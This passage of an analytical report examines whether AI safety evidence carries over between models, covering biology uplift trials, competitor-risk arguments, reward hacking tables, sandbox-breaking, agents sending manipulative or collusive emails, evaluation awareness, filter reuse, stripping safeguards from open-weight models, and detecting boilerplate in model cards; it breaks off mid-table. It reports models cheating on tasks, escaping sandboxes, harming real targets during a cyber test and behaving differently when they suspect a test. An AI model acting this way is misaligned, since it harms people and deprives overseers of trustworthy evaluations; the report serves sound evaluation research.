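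These results probably rule out a very large effect for those models, but not a moderate one. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

The paper was published on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the trial ended. Participants had started with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series. GPT-5 became available partway through, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. By publication, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.2 and Google had replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro.

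In a post for METR (2026), one of the people who ran the trial estimates that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so the author thinks a trial for every release is infeasible. The post proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year and using quicker tests for models released in between. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly easy.

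This proposal depends on companies being able to correct their mistakes. If a trial shows that a model on a company's own servers is more dangerous than the company thought, the company can tighten the safeguards, but it can't do that for a model people have already downloaded.

Trials on computers are quicker than laboratory trials, but they measure different skills. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a study in which novices answered biology questions and did coding tasks, with or without models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Novices with models scored 0.277 on a virology test, compared with 0.051 for those without. Overall accuracy was just over 17% with models and about 5% without.

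The paper describes the increase from 5% to 17% as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the figure. But accuracy rose only about three-and-a-half-fold. The 4.16 figure appears to be an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer instead of the share of right answers. The difference is small here, but a developer could easily carry the wrong number into its own calculations.

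The Amazon study is the largest of the three, with 527 participants. It measured the quality of written attack plans. One group planned without the model, another planned with it, and a third group planned without it and then used it to revise. Experts scored the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

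In all four domains, experts rated some of the model's instructions as expert-level, but only the radiological plans improved materially. In biology, expert-level instruction evidently wasn't enough to produce much better plans. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts could only estimate whether they would work.

In their July 2026 study, Gupta and colleagues identify the model only as "a pre-release frontier model". Amazon knows which model it tested and can use the result in its later assessments. Another developer can reuse the method but can't tell whether its own model resembles the one tested.

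The three studies measure different outcomes (answering questions, writing a plan and growing cells), so their results can't simply be averaged. The large effect on biology questions and the small effect in the laboratory may both be correct.

Shorter trials can fit into a release schedule. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven developers to have run a human uplift trial. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview included two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic biological scenarios. So developers can sometimes get model-specific evidence about written plans, though evidence about hands-on laboratory work will usually be older.

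An older trial can still be useful background, as the Gemini 2.5 Pro trial was in Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro, but it would be much weaker evidence on its own. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still cites the Active Site trial in September 2026, but states that the models were from mid-2025, so readers can judge how far to rely on it.

### Risk compared with a competitor's model

A developer can also admit that its model gives real help and argue that this changes little, because people can already get the same help elsewhere. That is a claim about marginal risk, and it depends on the baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from GovAI, distinguish several:

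- a world in which the attacker has no AI model
- human performance on the same tasks
- the models available at an earlier date, such as 2023
- the company's own previous model
- a competitor's model

As of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to the competitor baseline in some way. Williams and colleagues find this unusual. It is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator that it can relax its safety measures because more passengers have died on a rival's flights.

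There is a serious case for lowering safeguards when a rival already offers the same dangerous help with weaker ones. A determined attacker can go to the rival, so strict safeguards on a second model would cost money and put the company at a disadvantage without preventing many attacks. Under its framework, OpenAI can lower its safeguards in this situation only if it has rigorously confirmed the facts and judges that overall risk won't meaningfully increase. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

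To make this argument, a company has to show that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't add much risk. It will struggle to show any of this from outside, because rivals choose which scores to publish and may keep some safeguards secret. In Reynolds's terms, the company doesn't know enough about the object or the conditions to say whether they match.

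Even with perfect information, total misuse risk would stay the same only if attackers knew that the rival's model could help them, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

The argument is even weaker for other risks. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it, whichever company provides it. And if each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, releasing both instead of just one raises the chance of at least one escape from 1% to almost 2%.

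The main objection is that companies can use each release to justify the next. Williams and colleagues worry about a "race to the bottom", in which one careless company lowers the standard for everyone, and about small increases that nobody notices until they have added up. Suppose each new model makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the best existing model does. Each company can truthfully say that its release adds only 10%. After ten releases, attacks are about 2.6 times as likely to succeed (1.1¹⁰), but no company has had to justify the total increase.

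Comparing each model with what was available at a fixed date, such as 2023, would show the total increase, but it would exaggerate how much any one company could prevent by holding back its own model. A developer could report both the increase over what is available now and the increase since the fixed date. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend that developers periodically check whether cumulative progress should change the threshold for release.

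Their framework also asks developers to compare open-weight models with existing tools, including proprietary models, and to put the most effort into testing those that exceed the closed frontier. An open model with exactly the same abilities as a closed one can still add risk. A company can monitor a model on its own servers and add filters later, but anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model and pass it on.

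California and New York laws limit this kind of argument because they don't let a developer discount information available only from a rival's model.

### One chain, join by join

Suppose a developer releases a model in December 2026 that outscores every model from the Active Site trial on biology tests. The developer claims that the model adds little to the risk of a biological attack by a novice. It argues that a lack of laboratory skill stops novices, and that a large trial found no significant benefit from chatbots. The evidence in this hypothetical case is real.

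| Join | Fields that change | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "laboratory skill is a main barrier" to the trial's core tasks | Population, conditions | Supported | Only 6.6% of novices without chatbots finished, even with equipment and materials provided |
| From the same claim to cell culture alone | Outcome | Defeated | 55.3% of novices without chatbots succeeded |
| From the trial's results to "mid-2025 chatbots gave no material help" | Population | Unresolved | The plausible range runs from a reduction in success to more than a doubling |
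| From mid-2025 chatbots to the new model, on the assumption that it is no more capable | Object, period | Defeated | The new model outscores all of them in biology |
| From laboratory tasks to real attacks | Population, conditions, outcome | Unresolved | The trial left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and carrying out the whole process from start to finish |

The developer can't assume that the old result still applies to the new model, but that doesn't prove the new model is dangerous. Whether it materially helps novices is unknown until somebody tests it.

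Even a perfect trial of laboratory tasks would still be weak evidence about real attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Their informed judgement is therefore that risk would not rise in proportion to success in the laboratory.

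The developer could strengthen part of its argument by testing the new model directly. In June 2026, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5, saying that it gave limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, and described evaluations of that model. For laboratory work, the invented developer could reuse Active Site's tasks and success criteria and give new participants the new model. If it also reused the old control group to save money, the two groups would differ in more than the model they used, because nobody would have assigned people to them at random.

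## Do findings about behaviour and safeguards hold across models?

Findings about a model's abilities usually carry over in a predictable direction, because a stronger model generally does at least as well as a weaker one. Findings about propensities don't, because a more capable model may behave better or worse than its predecessor, and a developer can't tell which without testing it. Among safeguards, a filter that runs separately from the model can protect the next model too, but refusals are part of the model and can change whenever the developer trains it further.

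### How much related models differ

A language model gets much of its knowledge from a long first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Its propensities depend heavily on later stages, in which the developer rewards some behaviour and discourages other behaviour. Developers can revise these later stages without repeating the first, so two models with similar knowledge can behave quite differently.

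*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers results Anthropic reported in November 2026 on how often its models broke out of a sandbox (a closed-off test environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Applying the older model's rate to the newer one would have overstated the newer model's rate more than twelvefold. That error would have been on the side of caution, but it would be dangerous for a developer to borrow a low rate for a model whose actual rate is high.

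Behaviour can change substantially even under a single model name. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 addendum gives scores for the 15 August and 3 October 2025 versions of GPT-5 Instant. On difficult conversations with users who showed signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable answers rose from 25% to 94%. Some improvement was expected, because OpenAI had been working on sensitive conversations. On a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, the share rose from 68% to 85%. GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the October version on jailbreaks (98%) but slightly worse on mental health (88%).

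Training aimed at one trait can also affect another. In its October 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic notes that the model was less emotive and less positive than earlier ones, and thinks this came at least partly from its efforts to stop models flattering users.

A change can also affect only some kinds of safety. Gemini 3.8 Flash did 5.4 points worse than 3.7 Flash on safety across languages, but Google DeepMind reports that its main text safety score improved by 0.4 points and its image score didn't change. Someone who reran only the main text safety test would have missed the regression.

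Even the ranking of two models may change from one test to the next. The Haiku 4.5 card includes tests of reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that technically completes a task but defeats its purpose. The table gives the share of tasks on which each model did this.

| Model | Coding tasks that invite shortcuts | Impossible tasks | Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to cheat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
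| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 30% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14% | 80% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16% | 85% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 60% | 33% | 5% |

Anthropic found that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 cheated about equally often on average, but Haiku 4.5 cheated more on the coding tasks and less on the impossible ones. Haiku 3.5 cheated by far the most on the coding tasks, yet it was the least likely to cheat on an impossible task when told not to. A developer that borrowed the average, or the result of one test, could easily misjudge how often a model cheats on the other tests.

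### Tests of many models at once

Studies that run one test on many models give a better idea of how far propensities vary. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined emails that AI agents sent while trading with one another. Some contained false claims, manipulation or proposals to collude. The share of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5% for the best model to 38.1% for the worst.

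Knowing which company made a model didn't help predict its rate. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, averaged 10.04 percentage points among versions within a family but was only 2.17 points among the family averages. Part of this gap arises because averaging evens out differences. If each family had four versions, a spread of 10 points within families would by itself produce a spread of about 5 points among the averages. The actual spread was smaller than that, so the study contains no sign that family matters.

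Some of the variation among versions is probably noise. Sample sizes ranged from 21 to 469 per model, and in a sample of 21, a model that misbehaves 20% of the time could easily score 10% or 30%. The paper treats its ranking of models as descriptive, not stable.

Behaviour also depends on the situation. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026) tested 23 models in 11 environments and varied 12 of their features to see which ones led to unsanctioned behaviour. Six features were strategic, which roughly means that a model pursuing its own aims would have reason to care about them, and six were not. The two groups explained about equal amounts of behaviour. The influence of the strategic features didn't change as models became more capable, though there was some evidence that sensitivity to conflicting goals was increasing. Findings about what influences many models may carry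 over to a new model better than any one model's rate of unsanctioned behaviour. A developer can use them to design its tests, but not to predict how the new model will score.

It therefore matters whether a developer borrows the claim that a behaviour can occur or the claim that it occurs at a certain rate. In the commerce study, every model tested sent at least one misaligned email in at least half of its runs, so the claim that such agents sometimes send them held for all of them, although the rates differed about elevenfold.

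A serious incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, shows the same difference. In the summer of 2026, AISI was testing models' hacking skills with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards off, took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. According to the news site Forkast, AISI ran 122 tests on seven models and found such actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

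If the 43 runs are part of the 122, Mythos 5 did this in 21% of its runs and the other six models together in about 1% of theirs. Mythos 5 was clearly unusual, but the other models averaged only about 13 runs each, and a model that misbehaves in 10% of runs would have no incidents in 13 runs about a quarter of the time. The absence of incidents in this test would therefore be weak evidence that a particular model was safe, and even weaker evidence that its successor was.

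AISI researchers later recreated the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5 but got similar results with other companies' models. Other developers therefore have good reason to test for this behaviour and prepare safeguards against it, but they can't assume that their own models do it 21% or 1% of the time.

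Measured rates also depend on how well evaluators detect the behaviour. In a study of cheating during its evaluations, AISI calls its figures lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some attempts. Two organisations that use different monitors may report different rates even when their models behave identically.

### When a model suspects a test

Testing the new model avoids the need to borrow rates from other models, but a model that detects signs of a test may behave differently in real use.

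One of Anthropic's test suites for Haiku 4.5 had three families of scenarios, in which a model could blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5 behaved almost perfectly, but it often remarked that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic decided not to report full results because it didn't trust them to represent what the model would do in a real emergency. It added that poor results would still have been concerning. This approach is sensible, since good behaviour might mean only that the model recognised the test.

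Anthropic's main automated audit had the same problem on a smaller scale. About 9% of 830 transcripts contained clear signs that Haiku 4.5 suspected a test, more than three times the rate for Opus 4.1, even though the company had filtered the scenarios for realism.

Anthropic filled the gap with evidence borrowed from Sonnet 4.5, a similar model. It concluded that Haiku 4.5's suspicion was very unlikely to be hiding urgent problems, partly because Haiku was less capable than Sonnet. It also relied on Sonnet's good behaviour in real use and on an audit of Sonnet's internal workings, which it didn't repeat for Haiku. The reward hacking results are a reason for caution, because the two models didn't always behave alike. But Anthropic claimed only that urgent hidden problems were very unlikely, and Sonnet's record with real users doesn't depend on artificial tests. The borrowed evidence reasonably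 supports that modest claim, though it couldn't establish how often Haiku misbehaves.

By late 2026 the problem was much larger. In December, AISI reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind AISI's announcement, that many of the properties that make it possible to catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

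The published figures on test awareness measure different things, so they can't be lined up as a trend:

| Model | What evaluators counted | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Audit transcripts in which the model clearly voiced suspicion | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Evaluations the model correctly identified | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Interactions in which the model disclosed its awareness | 2.3% |
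| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts in which suspicion appeared to shape a choice | 43% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release | Cases in which the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the source of the Opus 4.6 figures, also reports that the model's predecessor identified 72% of evaluations and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. Opus 4.6 was therefore better at recognising tests but mentioned them less often, so an evaluator who counted only those mentions would have concluded that evaluation awareness was declining.

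The 43% figure comes from Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, compares it with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic measured how often suspicion occurs but gave little or no estimate of how it changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction.

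The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they suspect a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by the head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that removing a model's awareness of a test made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding awareness made it rarer. This suggests that ordinary test results make models look safer than they are. In AISI's investigation, however, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the real people it was targeting were part of a simulation, and attacked them anyway. Suspecting a test may sometimes make a model behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

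Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues call its justifications invalid and recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when a model seems to believe it is in a simulation.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in tests related to the AISI incident. The possible reasons are better training and greater awareness of being evaluated, and they affect how to interpret the fall in sandbox-breaking from 39% to 3.1%. The improvement should largely carry over to real use if it comes from training, but some of it may not if it comes from awareness. A drop this large is probably not all due to awareness,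 since Mythos 5 also often thought it was in a simulation, but the two percentages alone don't show how much awareness contributed.

When a model suspects that nearly every scenario is a test, its average rate of misbehaviour can hide a serious problem. In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 30 of 1,000 scenarios, or 3%. It suspects that 960 of them are tests and takes the other 40 to be real. If 20 of the 30 cases occur in those 40 scenarios, its rate there is 50%. Developers could report the two groups separately, although the scenarios that seem real may also differ in other ways, such as being simpler.

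A more direct method is to suppress the model's internal signs of suspicion and run the test again. According to Apollo Research (2026), Anthropic did this kind of test with Mythos Preview. Apollo argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to do the same. Without that access, they may have to rely on the developer's word that suspicion made little difference.

Monitoring real use also helps, because test results can differ from real use even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. OpenAI tried GPT-5.1 with some users before launching it. In the company's prepared tests, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor at avoiding unhealthy emotional dependence (78.5% acceptable answers, down from 81.2%), but early data from users showed an improvement, with high statistical confidence. Both results may be right, because the prepared tests used unusually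 hard conversations and the users' conversations were mostly ordinary.

Experience with earlier models can't fully make up for these weaknesses. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gives four arguments that its models don't have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, and also based on its assessment of the current ones, but only "somewhat unlikely" based on how the models were trained. Together, the arguments make a strong case if they are independent. But if the earlier models also behaved better because they suspected they were being tested, the two stronger arguments could fail for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges that models may suspect tests more often than it believes, and that their propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

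### Filters, instructions and refusals

Some safeguards sit outside the model, which is how Anthropic can offer one model as both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. A developer who puts an existing filter around a new model can reuse much of the evidence about that filter, such as how often it detects dangerous requests, because attackers' requests don't depend much on the model. A filter that checks the model's answers needs more retesting, because a new model may phrase the same dangerous information differently.

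A stronger model may also need a stricter filter, since each answer that gets through could do more harm. Anthropic reused Fable 5's biological safeguards for Fable 5.1 but updated the cyber filters. Because the new model was better at hacking, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for the cyber filters and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. It also retested the model's own responses to requests covered by Anthropic's usage policy, and the results were mixed compared with Mythos 5.

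The Haiku 4.5 card shows how much a safeguard's effect can depend on the model it protects. When Anthropic added filters against malicious instructions hidden in files or websites, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 27.8% to 7.6% for Haiku 4.5 but only from 22.0% to 17.4% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic may have improved the filters between the two sets of tests, so the difference may not come entirely from the models.

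Written instructions depend on the model even more, because they work only if the model follows them. Anthropic tested the same two standard instructions on three models, using requests for malicious code. The instructions raised the refusal rate from 69% to 96% for Haiku 4.5 and from 67% to 97% for Sonnet 4.5, but only from 70% to 77% for the older Haiku 3.5. They also made Haiku 4.5 less helpful with legitimate security work, so Anthropic rewrote them before release. A developer that reuses instructions like these has to measure their effect again for each model.

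Refusals trained into the model need retesting most of all. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 addendum roughly follows this principle. OpenAI carried over its general approach to safeguards from GPT-5, as well as its decision to treat the models as High risk in biology and chemistry and apply the matching protections. It retested the models' own behaviour, covering 13 categories of difficult conversation, resistance to jailbreaks, and harmful requests that included images. For cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, it evaluated near-final builds and concluded that neither GPT-5.1 model had a plausible chance of reaching the High threshold.

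The new measurements showed declines that OpenAI could not have known about from GPT-5's scores. GPT-5.1 Thinking gave acceptable answers in 74.7% of the difficult conversations involving harassment, down from 81.5% for its predecessor, and in 93.6% of image tests about self-harm, down from 97.6%. However, OpenAI reported no new results on how well the biological safeguards worked with GPT-5.1.

Users' experience of a filter is also poor evidence of its strength. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2's safeguards blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic says they are as strong as the previous model's. Both can be true if the filters now block fewer harmless requests by mistake. Counting blocked requests can't show whether the filters still stop dangerous ones, so evaluators have to test this by trying to get past them.

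### Modified copies of open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, other people can change the model and pass it on. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that safety test results for the original don't carry over to these changed copies. After a developer tests a model and finds it safe, someone else might remove its refusals, combine it with another model or connect it to powerful tools, and nobody has to test the result before people use it.

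Toh and Jain cite studies in which researchers removed safety training from open models with a few hundred examples and at most a few hundred dollars of computing. In one of them, further training weakened a model's refusals even though the data was harmless. Most of these studies are several years old and used models far less capable than today's, so the exact costs may no longer apply. But the basic problem remains, because anyone with a model's parameters can keep training it.

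Companies that host their models can face similar attacks if they let customers train custom versions. But unlike developers of open-weight models, they can watch for abuse and withdraw access.

Results about ability carry over better. If the original can already help with a dangerous task, a copy probably can too unless someone has damaged that ability, and extra training or tools may make the copy more capable. For an open-weight release, a developer should therefore test a version of the model without refusals and base its risk argument on what that version can do. Toh and Jain also want developers to test whether safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away. Such a test can reveal a weak safeguard, but a safeguard that survives may still fail against a method the evaluators didn't try.

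People who adapt an open model have to gather their own evidence. If the original model card reports that the model refuses dangerous requests, someone who has trained it further needs to check that it still does. Many developers on Hugging Face seem to copy the card's risk section instead.

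## How can an evaluator detect boilerplate?

Boilerplate is text that would read the same for many models, so it gives little information about the one under assessment. On Hugging Face, copied risk sections are easy to find because the originals are on the same site. A frontier developer is more likely to reuse its own wording from one release to the next, with the names changed. An evaluator can look for this quickly by comparing the texts with software. Tracing each claim to its evidence takes much longer, and repeating a test requires access to the model, so text comparison is most useful for deciding which claims to trace and which tests to repeat.

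### Measures from company filings

Accounting researchers have studied boilerplate for years. Companies listed in the United States file an annual report (10-K) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since 2005 the SEC has required a risk-factor section in this report, and it tells companies to avoid generic risks that could apply to any firm. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) gives the example of Eagle Materials, a building-materials company that warned briefly that economic conditions might affect the value of its pension assets. An SEC reviewer called this "too broad and generic".

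One way to measure such text is to compare a document with its predecessor. Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms’ Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, did this for management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), the part of a 10-K in which managers explain the company's results. They used cosine similarity, which treats each text as a list of word counts:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

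To get A · B, the software multiplies the two texts' counts for each word and adds up the results. Dividing by the magnitudes of the two count vectors stops a text from scoring higher just because it is longer. The similarity is 1 if both texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common.

Brown and Tucker's score measures how much a text has changed, so its basic form is 1 minus the similarity. As Lang and Stice-Lawrence explain in *Textual analysis and international financial reporting* (2015), Brown and Tucker also gave very common words less weight and adjusted for document length, because longer texts are more likely to contain any given word.

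Companies that went through larger economic changes rewrote their MD&A more. Share prices also moved more when a company filed a heavily rewritten MD&A, but analysts' revisions to earnings forecasts were unrelated to how much the MD&A had changed. Over about a decade, MD&As grew longer but changed less from year to year, and the price reaction weakened.

Lang and Stice-Lawrence looked instead for wording that many companies share. They collected English-language annual reports for 1998–2011 from more than 15,000 companies in 42 countries outside the US and counted every four-word phrase. They flagged a sentence if it contained a phrase found in at least 60% of reports from the company's home country. The most common phrases turned out to be mostly harmless expressions, such as "as a result of", or wording that regulators require. They therefore dropped any sentence with a phrase found in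 more than 80% of the country's reports or at least 75% of all reports worldwide. The measure is then:

boilerplate share = words in flagged sentences / all words in the report

Companies with less boilerplate tended to have more liquid shares, more analysts following them and more institutional investors. Boilerplate also fell when countries required companies to adopt international accounting standards. Lang and Stice-Lawrence warn that it is hard to infer causes from these results.

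Hope and colleagues counted specific details. Their measure covers seven categories:

specificity = (people + places + organisations + percentages + sums of money + times + dates) / all words in the section

In one example, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" contains two specific names in nine words, so it scores 0.22 for specificity. A version that refers to "one of our geographic segments" and "one supplier" names neither, so it scores 0.

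To check the measure, Hope and colleagues asked accounting students to rate a sample of risk sections. The correlation between the ratings and the software's scores was 0.51, so the two agree on the general ranking but often differ on a single document. Share prices moved more, up or down, in the three days around a filing when its risk section was more specific. Analysts at Morgan Stanley also gave reliable ranges for future share prices only for companies with highly specific sections. Hope and colleagues then matched companies' 2006 scores with market reactions from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required risk sections, and found no connection. This makes it less likely that some other feature of the company explains the link between specificity and market reactions.

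Companies that spent heavily on research and development wrote less specific risk sections, which fits the idea that they feared helping competitors. AI developers have the same reason to be vague, and they also have security concerns. A vague passage therefore doesn't show that the developer lacks evidence for it.

Pressure from the SEC doesn't seem to have solved the problem. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) found in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* that companies' 10-K reports became longer, more repetitive and less specific between 1996 and 2013, with more boilerplate.

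### Using the measures on model cards

In its model cards for 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, Google describes its approach to safety evaluation only by referring readers to the previous model's card. The sentences in the two cards differ only in their version numbers and have a cosine similarity of 25/26, or 0.96. Software could find every such pair in a long card within seconds.

Cosine similarity ignores meaning. "The model did not reach the alert threshold" and "The model did reach the alert threshold" have a similarity of 0.95. Many programs first discard very common words, including "not", which raises the similarity to 1. An evaluator therefore has to read the passages that the software marks as unchanged, because one altered word may reverse the result.

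The phrase measure needs many documents. Google used the same claim about "meaningful new capabilities" in three of its five main Flash cards, which is 60%, just enough for a flag. But a sentence that appeared in all five would exceed the 80% limit and would not be flagged, however empty it was. With only five cards, each one changes the share by 20 percentage points. An evaluator would need cards from many developers and would have to choose new cut-offs.

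Specificity can even rank two cards in the wrong order. The frontier safety section of the 3.8 Flash card has about 110 words and only one item that clearly belongs to any of the seven categories, the date of Google's framework. The 3.7 Flash card's section is more than three times as long, and the same date is its only such item. It would therefore score lower, although it reports direct tests in every domain and the 3.8 Flash section reports none. A finding that some experts got usable information for both weapons scenarios is strong evidence about the model, even though it contains no names or percentages.

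An evaluator can also mistake boilerplate for model-specific evidence because it contains specific names. A company that names a supplier in its 10-K usually reveals something about itself, but a developer can name pathogens, published studies and earlier models throughout a biology chapter without reporting anything about the new model.

Standard wording can be useful because it makes reports easier to compare. Lang and Stice-Lawrence regard comparability as a good thing, and they also measured it, using the cosine similarity between each company's report and those of up to 30 others of similar size in the same industry. Companies whose reports were more like those of their American peers tended to attract more investors and analysts, as did companies with less boilerplate. The two results are compatible because a report can follow a common format and still contain its own findings. As the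 US accounting standards board puts it, "like things must look alike and different things must look different". If two developers both follow the STREAM checklist, an evaluator should expect their headings and descriptions of tests to match, but not their results.

Similar models naturally have similar cards, so an evaluator can compare the change in a card with the change in the model. Brown and Tucker likewise treat an unchanged MD&A as a warning sign only when the company has changed significantly. Between 3.6 and 3.7 Flash, scores rose from 48.6% to 65.3% on long software projects and from 17.0% to 30.4% on automating office workflows. Reusing the old safety assessment would have been suspicious after gains of that size, but Google wrote a new one.

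### Traces of reuse

Reused text often contains details that nobody updated. In the 3.8 Flash card, Google DeepMind tells readers where to find "the acceptable usage for Gemini 3.7 Flash", which is the wrong model. The matching sentence in the previous card correctly names 3.7 Flash and refers readers to the 3.6 Flash card. Whoever prepared the new card evidently updated the name of the card to consult but not the name of the model.

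Both cards contain other leftovers. A note under the table of automated safety scores describes the tone results as a comparison with Gemini 3 Flash, but the tables compare each model with its immediate predecessor. The same note explains instruction-following scores, which aren't in either table. The next paragraph refers to results "reported below", but they are above it.

Google also writes in both cards, published three weeks apart, that it has "recently strengthened" its protections against severe risks. It may have strengthened them twice, or it may have reused the sentence. Reusing it would matter more than leaving in a stale footnote, because a reader could take the sentence as news about the new model's safeguards.

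These traces show that Google reused text, but not that it reused test results. The two safety tables contain different figures, so the measurements are new even though the notes around them are old. An evaluator who finds such a trace should check the nearby evidence before drawing conclusions about it.

Evidence attributed to the wrong model is a more serious kind of trace. On 8 April 2026, the day after publishing the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic removed a quotation attributed to the new model that "actually came from Claude Opus 4.6". According to the card's changelog, Anthropic also corrected two model names and updated findings from Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of the group's report. In June, two days after publishing the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

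A single misplaced quotation is weak evidence about the rest of a long card, because staff who test several models side by side could easily mix up two transcripts. The mistake is public only because Anthropic keeps a changelog, and a company that corrected its cards without one would look more careful than it was. Evaluators should therefore save each version of a card and compare the copies. They can also search a new card for the name of every earlier model and check whether each mention belongs.

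### Coding a card claim by claim

To find out what evidence supports a report's claims, an evaluator has to list them and record where the evidence for each one comes from, which build the developer tested and when. Text comparison can't show this. The evaluator can also replace the model's name with another model's and check whether the claim would still be true. A claim that would be true of almost any model probably contains little information about this one.

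The 3.8 Flash card is short enough to serve as an example. Apart from the standard introduction, it has 20 parts with content of their own, which the table sorts by type.

| Content | Parts of the 3.8 Flash card | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| Only a reference to the 3.7 Flash card | Architecture, training dataset, data processing, hardware, software, acceptable usage, safety evaluation approach, safety policies | 8 |
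| Facts about the product, without test results | Description, dependencies, inputs, outputs, distribution, intended usage | 6 |
| Tests of 3.8 Flash | Benchmark approach, benchmark results, automated safety results, human red teaming | 4 |
| The card's own text plus a reference to the 3.7 Flash card | Known limitations, frontier safety assessment | 2 |

Eight of the 20 parts (40%) therefore contain only a reference to the previous card. Including the two mixed parts raises the share to 50%.

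None of the eight references leads directly to the information, because in the 3.7 Flash card Google refers readers to the 3.6 Flash card for all eight subjects. A reader who wants to know which safety policies apply to 3.8 Flash has to open at least two older cards and assume that nothing has changed since. Most of these references are harmless, because subjects such as training hardware have little to do with whether the model is dangerous. The frontier safety assessment matters far more, although it is only one of the 20 parts.

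Coding whole parts is quick, but it hides differences within them. The next table applies the full method to six individual claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Build and date of test | With another model's name |
|---|---|---|---|
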